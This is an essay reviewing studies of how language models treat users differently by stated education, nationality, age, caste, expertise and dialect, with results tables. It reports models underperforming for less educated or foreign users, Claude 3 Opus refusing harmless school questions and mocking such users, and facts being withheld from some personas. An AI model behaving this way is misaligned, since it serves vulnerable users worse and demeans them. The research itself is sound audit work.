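It is hard to say how much salary advice or book suggestions should vary between users, but most science questions have a single right answer. A model that gives that answer to only some users is plainly serving the others worse. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues put a short first-person biography of someone "very educated" or "very uneducated" before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed uneducated.

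Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, meaning that a model gives worse answers to users who seem less able to judge them. The word now more often describes a model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, but their result did not require intent. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that the models were not public and that there was no baseline score without a user biography. A gap between the two users could therefore mean that a model did worse than usual for the uneducated one or better than usual for the educated one.

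### A biography before each question

Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a broader version of the test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, three models that are now old. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. All were multiple choice, and the models were told to pick one option. In most conditions, the question followed a paragraph in which the user gave a name, a home country, some interests and other details. GPT-4 wrote most of these paragraphs from a prompt that asked for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated". For non-native speakers, the prompt added "and speaks poor English".

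In the first experiment, all three models scored lower on TruthfulQA for the less educated users than with no biography. But those biographies also differed in other details, so the researchers then wrote matched pairs of biographies for an American and an Iranian user. Each pair had the same hobbies and interests and very similar wording, but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

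| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian than with no biography. Neither low education nor Iranian origin had nearly as large an effect alone. Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the highly educated one, and it did as well for the highly educated Iranian as for the highly educated American. The pattern was similar but weaker on TruthfulQA, where Claude's score fell from 78.2 percent to 66.2 percent for the less educated Iranian.

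Education had no significant effect on GPT-4's performance on either set of questions in this test. But with a different group of less educated users, from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 failed 6 or 7 percent of SciQ questions instead of about 4 percent.

How much accuracy Claude lost also depended on the biography. In the second group, its scores for two less educated Iranians were about 80 percent, 10 points higher than for the one in the table. Each score is based on a single short biography, and models tend to caricature people when they write such biographies. A few sentences about a user could make Claude 3 Opus much less accurate, but these results are a poor guide to how much accuracy it would have lost with real Iranian users who had little schooling.

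Being foreign did not always lower Claude's score. To represent highly educated users, the researchers also adapted real biographies of doctoral students, changing names and countries. Claude did worse than usual for the Iranian students, but on TruthfulQA it did better than usual for the Chinese ones, scoring 81 to 82 percent. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in the name, and Claude's average on TruthfulQA was about two points lower for the women.

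### Refusals and mockery

Part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from refusals, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted separately from wrong answers. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for less educated Americans and 3.6 percent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2 percent of questions from each group.

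The 10.9 percent refusal rate is an average over several biographies, so it cannot show how much of the 26-point loss for one user came from refusals. Refusals could explain the whole loss only if that user was refused far more often than the group average. Whether the loss came from refusals or wrong answers matters because users may believe a wrong answer, but know to look elsewhere after a refusal.

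In many cases, Claude refused a less educated user but answered the same question correctly for a highly educated one. An earlier version of the paper, by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), quotes a reply in which Claude declined a technical question because it seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused to discuss certain topics with less educated users from Iran or Russia, including nuclear power, weapons, anatomy, Judaism and the 11 September 2001 attacks. Excessive caution might explain the refusals about weapons, but it less easily explains those about anatomy, since a school question on that subject poses no obvious danger.

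The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other models. One reply began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" Instead of answering the question, the reply parodied how someone like the user might talk, which is an extreme form of overaccommodation.

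Stated identity has affected refusals in newer models too, at least in small ones. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B on 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The user asked for a one-sentence response, and in some versions said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. When he said he was Black, the models refused more often and their responses differed more from the original Wikipedia text. Safety training makes models cautious about such topics, so the effect may be smaller for questions about subjects like chemistry.

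### Low education or distraction?

Llama 3 did worse on SciQ for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Sandbagging, or giving worse answers to people who seem uneducated, would produce the opposite result. A simpler explanation is that a paragraph about someone's life made it harder for a small model to answer the question correctly.

Not every biography had this effect. With the real biographies of doctoral students, Llama scored 89 to 91 percent on SciQ, slightly above its score with no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but Llama's scores for a highly educated American differed by more than 20 points between the two. Llama's loss must have depended on something in the particular text, not just on the presence of personal details. On TruthfulQA, the matched biographies raised its score from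 44 percent to between 46 and 50 percent.

Distraction is a much weaker explanation for Claude's results. The two Iranian users' biographies had the same hobbies and very similar wording, so they should have been about equally distracting, but Claude's SciQ scores for the two users were 25 points apart.

Several later studies have found that personal details can lower accuracy. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), adding simple information about the user to factual questions sometimes made models stop giving the correct answer, or refuse to answer because the information was irrelevant. Accuracy also fell for some types of user, such as credulous ones. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), a small model played a user and asked a "teacher" model about 100 facts that the small model did not know. When the teacher could draw on the user's personal history, the simulated users' accuracy afterwards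 was 10.5 percent lower on average than with an ordinary teacher.

Personal context does not always reduce accuracy much. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports tests of nine models on philosophy and law questions. When users stated an opinion, accuracy fell by an average of 14 or 15 percentage points. Adding personal context lowered it by only about one more point. The models apparently responded much more to the user's stated opinion than to other information about the user.

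These results concern personal details in general, while sandbagging requires a larger loss for particular groups. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) offers some evidence of such a loss on questions about emotions. Storing a user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of 15 models, nearly always for the worse, and more answers changed when the profile described someone disadvantaged. But a changed answer is not always worse, and a model has more reason to consider the person's circumstances when answering a question about feelings than one about chemistry.

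No one seems to have directly repeated Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest is probably the test of Llama 3.3 70B in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation*, but that model is also old. Current models would probably answer nearly all the SciQ questions correctly with no biography, so harder questions would make a repeat more informative.

It would also need more realistic users. People rarely introduce themselves by describing their poor English, although a product that stores facts about its users could give the model a similar description. Their English usually shows in how they write. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that 34 open models gave lower-quality answers to the least fluent prompts than to the most fluent ones. That could happen without a model treating the writer as uneducated, for instance if the request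 was harder to understand.

### Experts who hear fewer facts

Stated expertise also affects the answers of more recent models, but not in the direction that sandbagging would predict. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) audited the answers six commercial models gave to people who want to stop smoking. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, tested in April and May 2026.

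The researchers wrote twelve short self-descriptions, or personas, covering a novice, a fairly well-informed person and an expert at each of four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68). Each persona asked four questions from a published set of popular queries: how to quit smoking, and how to quit with gummies, with a necklace and while pregnant. Gummies and necklaces are not approved methods. The researchers asked each question five times with an extra instruction to the model and five times without it, and collected 2,880 answers in total.

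A program then searched each answer for seven kinds of fact: nicotine replacement (such as patches and gum), prescription drugs, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit lines and stopping all at once ("cold turkey"). Without the extra instruction, five of the six models gave experts fewer of these facts than novices. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet, which gave novices an average of 4.17 and experts 2.74. Claude Haiku's averages were 4.42 for novices and 3.44 for experts, and the gaps for Grok and the two Gemini models were between 0.3 and 0.6. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more facts, with an average of 4.92 against 4.72 for novices.

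The personas differed in more than expertise, so the cause of the different answers is uncertain. The 40-year-old novice was an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years. The expert of the same age was a lung doctor who had been "a closet smoker for years". When the doctor asked Claude Sonnet how to quit, the answer contained only two of the seven facts and discussed the shame that health workers who smoke often feel. The secrecy, rather than the medical training, may have prompted this answer. Yousefi and colleagues therefore describe their results as patterns across twelve scenarios and do not claim to have isolated the effect of expertise.

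Counting facts by searching for words may miss information that an expert gets in technical terms the program does not recognise. The two Claude models' answers to experts were no longer than those to novices, so there is no sign that the missing facts made room for a longer discussion of something else. But a short technical answer can contain a lot of information, and the researchers did not have human readers check the fact counts.

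Claude Sonnet named prescription drugs in at least 97 percent of its answers to each adult age group, so it must have mentioned them to nearly all the adult experts. It mostly left out other information for those experts, such as health risks and quit lines. The omission may be justified for a lung doctor, who already knows the health risks of smoking, but not everyone who claims some expertise can be assumed to know them, since one of the teenage experts' credentials was volunteering at a clinic.

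Novices got more facts than experts, but all six models were also more likely to refer them to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash included a referral phrase in 69 percent of its answers to novices and 26 percent of its answers to experts. Its answers averaged more than 1,100 words, so most of those with a referral probably gave advice too. Yousefi and colleagues describe the referrals as redirecting users instead of answering them, but their program only looked for the phrases.

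Experts fare better than other users on some tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine models that carry out tasks on a computer. All nine did worse when given versions of the requests written for particular kinds of user, but the drop was smallest for experts. Experts may describe tasks more precisely, which would also help a human assistant.

### Teenagers and prescription drugs

The largest differences in the smoking audit were between age groups. Every model named prescription drugs for quitting (the main ones are varenicline and bupropion) less often to 16-year-olds than to any other age group. GPT-5.5 named them in 22 percent of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88 percent of its answers to 40- and 68-year-olds. Across the six models, the gap between 16-year-olds and the age group told about the drugs most often ranged from 32 to 67 percentage points.

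Some of this difference is medically appropriate. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved these drugs for adolescents who want to stop smoking, and the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues guidance on preventive care, does not recommend them for this group. However, the panel based its position on a lack of evidence, not on evidence of harm. In a trial published in 2025, varenicline combined with counselling substantially increased the number of people aged 16 to 25 who stopped vaping nicotine. The trial is relevant to one of the teenage personas, who had started with vaping and moved on to cigarettes.

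A model can also mention a drug without recommending it. It could tell a 16-year-old that varenicline exists but that doctors do not normally prescribe it at that age, and explain why. The program counted any mention of a drug, whether the answer recommended it or warned against it, so its counts do not show how many teenagers got that explanation. But an answer that did not name the drugs cannot have explained why they were unsuitable. Claude Sonnet's answer to the teenage novice did not mention medication. It advised talking to a trusted adult and suggested that a school nurse or counsellor could help.

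Guidance about minors also cannot explain the differences among adults. Gemini 2.5 Pro named prescription drugs in 37 percent of its answers to 21-year-olds and 75 percent of those to 68-year-olds, although the same recommendations apply to both. Smoking history may be a reason, since one of the 21-year-olds had only begun smoking at parties, while the older personas had smoked for decades.

A high rate is not always a sign of good advice, because these rates include the pregnancy question, which every persona asked, including the 68-year-olds. The Task Force does not recommend prescription drugs or nicotine replacement during pregnancy, but when given no further instructions, the models named prescription drugs in 62 to 90 percent of their answers to that question.

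### Testing a factual floor

Yousefi and colleagues then tested whether a short system prompt could reduce these differences. The prompt required the model to name at least the nicotine replacement options, prescription drugs, withdrawal symptoms, behavioural support and health risks whenever they were relevant, but left tone and wording free. The model was not allowed to omit drug names because a user seemed young, shorten an answer because a user seemed young or inexpert, or refer users to an authority instead of answering. For pregnant users, the prompt instructed the model not to recommend the drugs and to suggest seeing a healthcare provider.

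The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model named prescription drugs. The last column gives the average number of facts out of seven, leaving out the pregnancy question.

| Model | Age 16, before → after | Older ages, before → after | Facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 → 100 | 70–88 → 93–100 | 4.10 → 4.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 → 97 | 97–98 → 95–97 | 3.71 → 5.08 |
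| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 → 93 | 78–90 → 93–95 | 5.01 → 5.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 → 87 | 37–75 → 83–93 | 4.41 → 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 → 83 | 83–88 → 78–83 | 4.86 → 6.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | 55 → 75 | 98–100 → 75–85 | 6.14 → 5.53 |

The gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest rates shrank by 25 points in Claude Haiku and 62 points in GPT-5.5, with the other models in between. No gap was larger than 10 points afterwards. The difference between experts and novices narrowed in only three of the five models that had given experts fewer facts.

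Total coverage rose in four models, barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell in Grok. Part of Grok's decline was intended, because the prompt discouraged methods without good evidence, and mentions of going cold turkey fell from 56 to 4 percent. But mentions of health risks also fell, from 83 to 63 percent, although the prompt required them. Grok's answers became less than half as long, and it seems to have cut some of the required facts while shortening them.

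With the prompt, Grok also named prescription drugs less often to adults, but most of the drop came from the pregnancy question rather than from telling all adults less. The share of its answers about pregnancy that named the drugs fell from 90 to 12 percent. Those answers make up a quarter of the total, so this change alone would lower the overall rate by about 20 points. The other five models still named the drugs to pregnant users but warned against taking them, and in a spot check the researchers found no answer that recommended them.

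The prompt asked for five of the seven facts that the program counted, so an improvement in these scores is not surprising. It shows that current models can follow such an instruction for different users, but the audit did not test whether people understood the answers or found them more helpful. Giving everyone the same facts does not require longer answers. With the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash covered slightly more facts in less than half as many words.

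The main flaw in this floor was that it treated 16-year-olds like adults. It fixed an omission, but it could also push a model towards recommending drugs that are not approved for the user's age. Yousefi and colleagues suggest making the floor depend on age, as it already did on pregnancy, with different information for minors. Someone would then have to update the exceptions as medical evidence changes. The results also varied enough between models that a developer would need to test the prompt on each one, and again after an update.

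### Assumed wealth and financial advice

Researchers can check medical answers against guidelines, but financial advice depends much more on the user's circumstances. When users do not state their income or savings, a model may rely on assumptions about people like them. Mahajan (2026) tested this in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, using 31,734 GPT-4o answers to invented Indian users. The request for advice stayed the same, while the user's gender, age, education, job status, caste and location varied.

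GPT-4o also had to estimate each user's wealth, monthly income and savings, both now and after following the advice. Mahajan added the three amounts together. In 702 matched pairs that differed only in gender, the combined estimate before the advice averaged 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women, a gap of 60 percent. After the advice, it averaged 386,900 rupees for men and 263,600 for women, a gap of 47 percent.

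About four fifths of the final gap in rupees came from what GPT-4o assumed about the users before it gave any advice. The rest came from larger projected gains for men, which averaged about 122,000 rupees, compared with 98,000 for women. Such assumptions could still affect real advice, but the model would have less to guess if a user stated their actual savings.

The gap between a typical man and a typical woman was also smaller than the gap between the averages. The median starting amount was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a gap of 8 percent, which grew to 20 percent after the advice. A few profiles with very high estimates, many of them for older people, pulled the averages up. GPT-4o's average estimate of current wealth was about 14,000 rupees for 25-year-olds and 699,000 for 70-year-olds.

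When Mahajan added the user's district, the average gap fell to 2.5 percent before the advice and 7.9 percent afterwards. She concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it has no information about where someone lives. But age could explain at least some of the drop. The users in the gender-only set were between 18 and 70, while those with a district all seem to have been 25. At that age, the median difference in starting amounts was zero even without a district.

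Mahajan also used another model to compare the advice in paired answers. The model found bias in about 96 percent of the pairs that differed only in gender. It found that men got more suggestions about investing, starting a business and building up assets, while women got more about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy. People who reviewed 200 of the model's assessments agreed with 97 percent of them.

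A simple word search found much smaller differences. Nearly every answer mentioned a saving or investment product. Risky assets such as shares appeared in 53 percent of answers to men and 49 percent of answers to women, a gap that could be due to chance. The judge may still have been right, because a word search misses differences in emphasis. But two answers to the same user would also differ somewhat, and comparing such pairs would show how often the judge reports bias where there is none.

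Caste produced larger differences in what the answers covered. India's official categories include Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have faced long-standing discrimination, and Other Backward Classes, a broader group of disadvantaged communities. Everyone else is in the General category. The estimates GPT-4o gave after its advice were 73,000 to 114,000 rupees lower for the three disadvantaged groups than for General users. When users did not mention caste, the model's default estimates were about the same as for the more advantaged General group.

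Government schemes came up in 34 percent of answers to General users, 56 percent for Other Backward Classes, 71 percent for Scheduled Castes and 74 percent for Scheduled Tribes. Mentioning schemes more often could help people who qualify for support they had not heard of, and some Indian schemes are reserved for these groups. But the schemes in Mahajan's word list, such as Jan Dhan bank accounts and the Atal pension, are mostly open to people of any caste. A low-income General user would have just as much reason to hear about them.

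## Does writing style alone change advice and decisions?

Most users in those experiments stated facts about themselves, such as their education, caste or medical training, but many real users reveal such things only through how they write. To test whether style alone matters, researchers change a text's wording while keeping its content the same. Models judge a writer much more harshly when the text is in a stigmatised dialect. When models decide what to do about a complaint or a symptom, the average differences between groups are usually small, but rewording a message can still change the decision.

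### Judging the writer

In 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues played listeners recordings of the same passage in English and French and asked them to rate the speakers' personalities. The listeners did not know that each bilingual speaker had recorded both versions, or "guises". If they rated the same person differently in the two languages, the language was the likely reason. Sociolinguists call this a matched-guise experiment and have since used it to study attitudes to many accents and dialects.

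Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, brought the method to language models. They showed models tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like. For each adjective, they compared how likely the model was to use it after each version:

association = average of log [P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | Standard English)]

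If "lazy" has a probability of 2 percent after the first version and 1 percent after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

The models associated the dialect with words such as "dirty" and "lazy". They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and gave them harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases. Larger models and models trained on human feedback were no less prejudiced. In one version of the test, the Standard English tweets were translations of the dialect tweets, so only the dialect differed. In another, the two sets also differed in meaning, as they would in real life, so that version cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of topic.

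The prejudice persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. They were also 69 points less likely to say the writer sounded educated and 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable. Sixteen rated the writer as less intelligent.

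"Professional" partly describes how formal a text is, which makes the 77-point gap less alarming. Törnberg's versions used forms such as "ain't" and "gon'", which many people would call informal without thinking less of the writer. The gaps for hireability and intelligence are more worrying, because the two versions conveyed the same information about the person.

Names had the opposite effect on hireability, with all 19 models slightly favouring applicants whose names are associated with Black Americans. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid discrimination by name, which auditors can easily spot, but have done little about discrimination by dialect. This might also explain why GPT-5 handles career advice unevenly.

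The effect of naming the group is less clear. Hofmann and colleagues did not find the harsh judgements when they mentioned race explicitly. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling a tweet as African American English made the bias worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect from describing people as dialect speakers. Bui and colleagues also found bias in every model they tested when the only cue was the use of one of seven German dialects. Safety training may cover the names of racial groups better than the names of dialects, but the results may also differ because the studies used different models and questions.

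Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate each tweet in 2,019 pairs on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The two tweets in a pair had the same meaning and differed in little except dialect. The gap between the ratings of the two dialects grew when a model saw both tweets at once, as it might when ranking job applicants, although other versions of Llama did not consistently show this. A model comparing the tweets had almost nothing but dialect to base its ratings on, whereas real applications would also differ in content. The researchers then trained a small Llama model to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This narrowed the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not reliably when it rated them together.

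Human translators wrote the Standard English tweets in these pairs. Harvey and colleagues found problems with such translations, so some of the differences in ratings may reflect politeness rather than dialect.

Prejudice against a dialect may depend on its prestige as well as its speakers' race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) studied housing-related judgements with four varieties of English, including Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias linked to both prestige and race.

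All these experiments asked models to judge the writer, which chatbot users rarely ask them to do. A model could rate someone's English lower and still give them the same advice. Dialect alone barely changed the recommendations that Kantharuban and colleagues studied.

### Profiling and arbitrariness

A model's decisions can depend on writing style in two ways. Profiling is a consistent difference in outcomes linked to the group a person's language suggests. Arbitrariness is a change in outcome caused by wording or chance, with no consistent link to a group. A model could have a serious problem with one and show little of the other.

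Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 complaints, each in two versions, one in the style of a college graduate and one in the style of someone who finished high school. In 20 cases it awards money only to the graduate's version, and in 16 cases only to the other. Two simple measures give very different results:

group gap = (20 − 16) / 1,000 = 0.4 percentage points

disagreement = (20 + 16) / 1,000 = 3.6 percent

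The group gap measures profiling, because decisions that favour one style cancel out those that favour the other. Disagreement counts every change, whichever version benefits. Consistent profiling would also raise disagreement, so it is not a pure measure of arbitrariness, but here most of the changes cancel out. The model would look fair if a study reported only the group gap, and erratic if it reported only disagreement.

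### Questions after a real conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used people's real writing instead of translations. They took 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had given details such as their age, gender and ethnicity. They added a question to the end of each conversation about a medical symptom, a legal right, eligibility for a government benefit, a politically charged fact or a starting salary, and tested every combination of conversation and question on Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The models gave a figure for the salary questions and answered yes or no to the rest.

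The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which a model's answers differed by a statistically significant amount between two groups. Llama's answers differed significantly between Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions. In some subjects, the score for Black users or for women was above 50 percent. About 5 percent of questions would show a significant difference by chance, so the models were clearly responding to something in the conversations. But with thousands of conversations for each question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

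The bias coefficient measures whether the differences across a whole subject consistently favour one group, and by how much. Both models recommended lower salaries to users who were not White, but the largest average gap was just over $400, about half a percent of an $80,000 salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the coefficients for gender and ethnicity seem to have been no larger than about 0.1 in log-odds, which would raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to about 52.5 percent.

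Some of these small biases are still troubling. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility. They were also less likely to advise older people to see a doctor than younger people with the same symptoms. When asked about political facts, they gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users and more conservative ones to Black and older users.

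The two models often favoured the same groups on medical and political questions, where the correlations between their coefficients were .68 for medical questions and .81 for political ones. On legal questions, the correlation was −.52, so groups that did better with one model tended to do worse with the other. The legal results are therefore hard to attribute to a stereotype that both models had learned.

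The sensitivity scores probably overstate how often ordinary answers would change, because Kearney and colleagues chose the versions of the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain. For example, they tried each symptom with several durations and several ways of asking for advice, and kept the combination that left the model closest to undecided. This makes the test better at detecting influences, but a model that is almost certain of its answer would be harder to sway.

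The design also cannot support the title's claim that "the way you talk" was responsible, because the conversations differed in topic as well as style. Participants were sometimes asked to discuss their values or something controversial, and some may have stated their identity. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation but not its topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that topic affected such answers more than the user's demographic group did. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

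### Complaints in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) separated profiling from arbitrariness most fully. Priest took real complaints about banks and other financial companies from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve all the facts. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two education levels and three socioeconomic levels.

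Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy (such as correcting a record) and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged the versions it had written. The third system, Jev, gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, and scored both models' versions. Priest explored 2,000 complaints, then finalized his main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new ones.

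Complaints in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people got slightly more generous remedies, while the kind of place a style suggested made no detectable difference. On the new complaints, the largest gap between groups in how often they were awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. That model awarded money in only 8.6 percent of cases, so complaints in the high-school style were about 5 percent less likely to get it. When Priest combined all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high- and low-status styles.

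Individual decisions were less stable:

| System | Two versions get different monetary decisions | Complaints where the 36 versions do not all agree | Effect of facts compared with the largest style gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% | 49 times |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% | 387 times |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% | 75 times |

The figures in the first column look small partly because the systems seldom awarded money. If GPT-4o-mini had awarded money at random to 8.6 percent of versions, two versions of the same complaint would have received different decisions about 16 percent of the time. The decisions actually differed about a quarter as often.

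Some of the disagreement was also unrelated to style. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again a few days later, about 3 percent of its choices between the three remedies changed. Priest estimated that style effects found in both sets of rewrites accounted for 1.6 percent of the variation in Jev's probability of awarding money across versions of a complaint. Another 47 percent depended on which model had written the versions, 39 percent mostly on the wording of particular rewrites, and 12 percent on chance and the order of the options. The 39 percent could also include style effects that appeared in only one model's rewrites.

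To check that the systems responded to the content of the complaints, Priest changed the facts. One edit added a documented bank error with a specific loss, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. He scored the three outcomes 0, 1 and 2. For GPT-4o-mini, the average score differed by 1.58 between the two edits, 49 times the largest gap between writing styles (about 0.03).

GPT-5-mini's ratio of 387 is high because its largest style gap was about 0.003, not because it responded more to facts. The same edits moved its average outcome by only 1.28. It showed the least profiling of the three systems but was also the most erratic, with the highest disagreement. The ratios also depend on which facts were chosen. A documented error by the bank is very strong evidence, and a weaker fact would give a lower ratio.

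Vocabulary, grammar, tone and the organisation of the complaint accounted for most of the gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions between writers of different apparent education and status. The effect of style on these decisions did not seem to depend on the model judging the writer accurately. When asked, it labelled 96 percent of the versions as written by someone young and 92 percent by someone with a college education, although half were meant to suggest the opposite in each case.

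The rewrites did not always preserve the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 compared a sample with the originals and found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3 percent of versions, while GPT-5.2 found one in 11.7 percent. For the same 40 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's answers disagreed 5.0 percent of the time across all versions and 4.7 percent across the versions that passed this check, so changed facts explain little of its instability.

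### Giving every complaint the same style

If style causes the gaps, a company could rewrite every complaint into one standard style before deciding it. Priest tested this with 500 complaints, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite all 36 versions of each in plain, polite English. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94 percent and its status gap by 87 percent, measured on the scale from 0 to 2. The model remained about as sensitive to the facts as before.

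The gaps in actual awards narrowed less. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the status gap fell only by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42. A repeat with 100 complaints, all decided on one day, was too small to confirm the reductions.

For Jev, rewriting the complaints in a standard style reversed the age and education gaps. Complaints in older and college-educated styles had done slightly better before the rewriting and did slightly worse afterwards, by similar amounts. Priest found that the rewriting removed most differences in grammar and formality but left some in vocabulary. When he rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and averaged Jev's results, the gaps almost disappeared.

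Neither method made individual decisions much more stable. Taking a majority vote across three standard styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement on monetary awards from 4.1 to 3.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A different standard rewrite might also have led to another decision. Rewriting makes complaints less emotional, which could hide signs that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends keeping the original complaint for the record and for any human who reviews the case.

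In his study, language models produced the writing styles, which may be cruder than the way real groups write, and he did not test dialect, race or English as a second language. The study also did not establish the correct remedy for any complaint, so it cannot show whether the more generous decisions were better.

### Typos and tone in patient messages

Medical questions often have an answer that doctors can check. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine changes to patients' messages and summaries. The changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put everything in capitals or lower case, or made the patient sound unsure ("kind of", "maybe") or more expressive ("wow", "really"). GPT-4 and three other models then advised whether patients should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have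 a test or referral.

Models can give different answers to an identical message, so the figures here subtract the rate at which that happened. Advice about managing at home changed 7 percentage points more often than this baseline when messages contained typos, 10 points more often when they used unsure language, and 13 points more often when they used expressive language. Advice about seeing a clinician and about tests usually changed less.

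The researchers emphasise that the changes led to less care, but their main measure counts only switches from more care to less, so it does not show how many patients' recommendations switched the other way. They also say the results show that the models are brittle, not that they reliably shift in one direction. In a second test, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points, with similar drops for typos, capital letters and a change of gender. Such similar drops would be odd if the models were responding to what each feature suggested about the patient.

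Expressive language may also carry medical information. A patient who says their chest "really" hurts might be in worse pain, and a human doctor could reasonably respond to that. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues therefore gave 36 medical students the same kinds of altered text. Changes to gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'.

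Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, repeated the comparison with ten physicians and five models. On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Expressive language lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10 points. In cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the text changed, average agreement fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points depending on the model, and by 3.6 points for GPT-4o.

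This is good evidence that the models reacted to changes that did not alter the physicians' decisions. The physicians' consistency is less informative, because the researchers chose cases on which the physicians were consistent. The models in this study also tended to recommend more care than patients needed, and the changes often made this worse. Together with the earlier emphasis on reduced care, this suggests that altering a message can push advice toward either more or less care.

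A model can give the same yes-or-no decision but leave more out of its explanation. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. They varied whether the wording was formal or colloquial and, separately, whether it suggested high or low health literacy, for instance by using or avoiding medical terms. Another model scored how much important information each answer left out, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

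Colloquial wording made almost no difference to this score, but wording that suggested low health literacy raised it by 0.12 points. Answers to the low-literacy wording were less complete and gave less practical guidance, although two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. All five models showed the effect, but it was much smaller than the gap between Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 2.95, and the other four, which averaged between 2.16 and 2.32.

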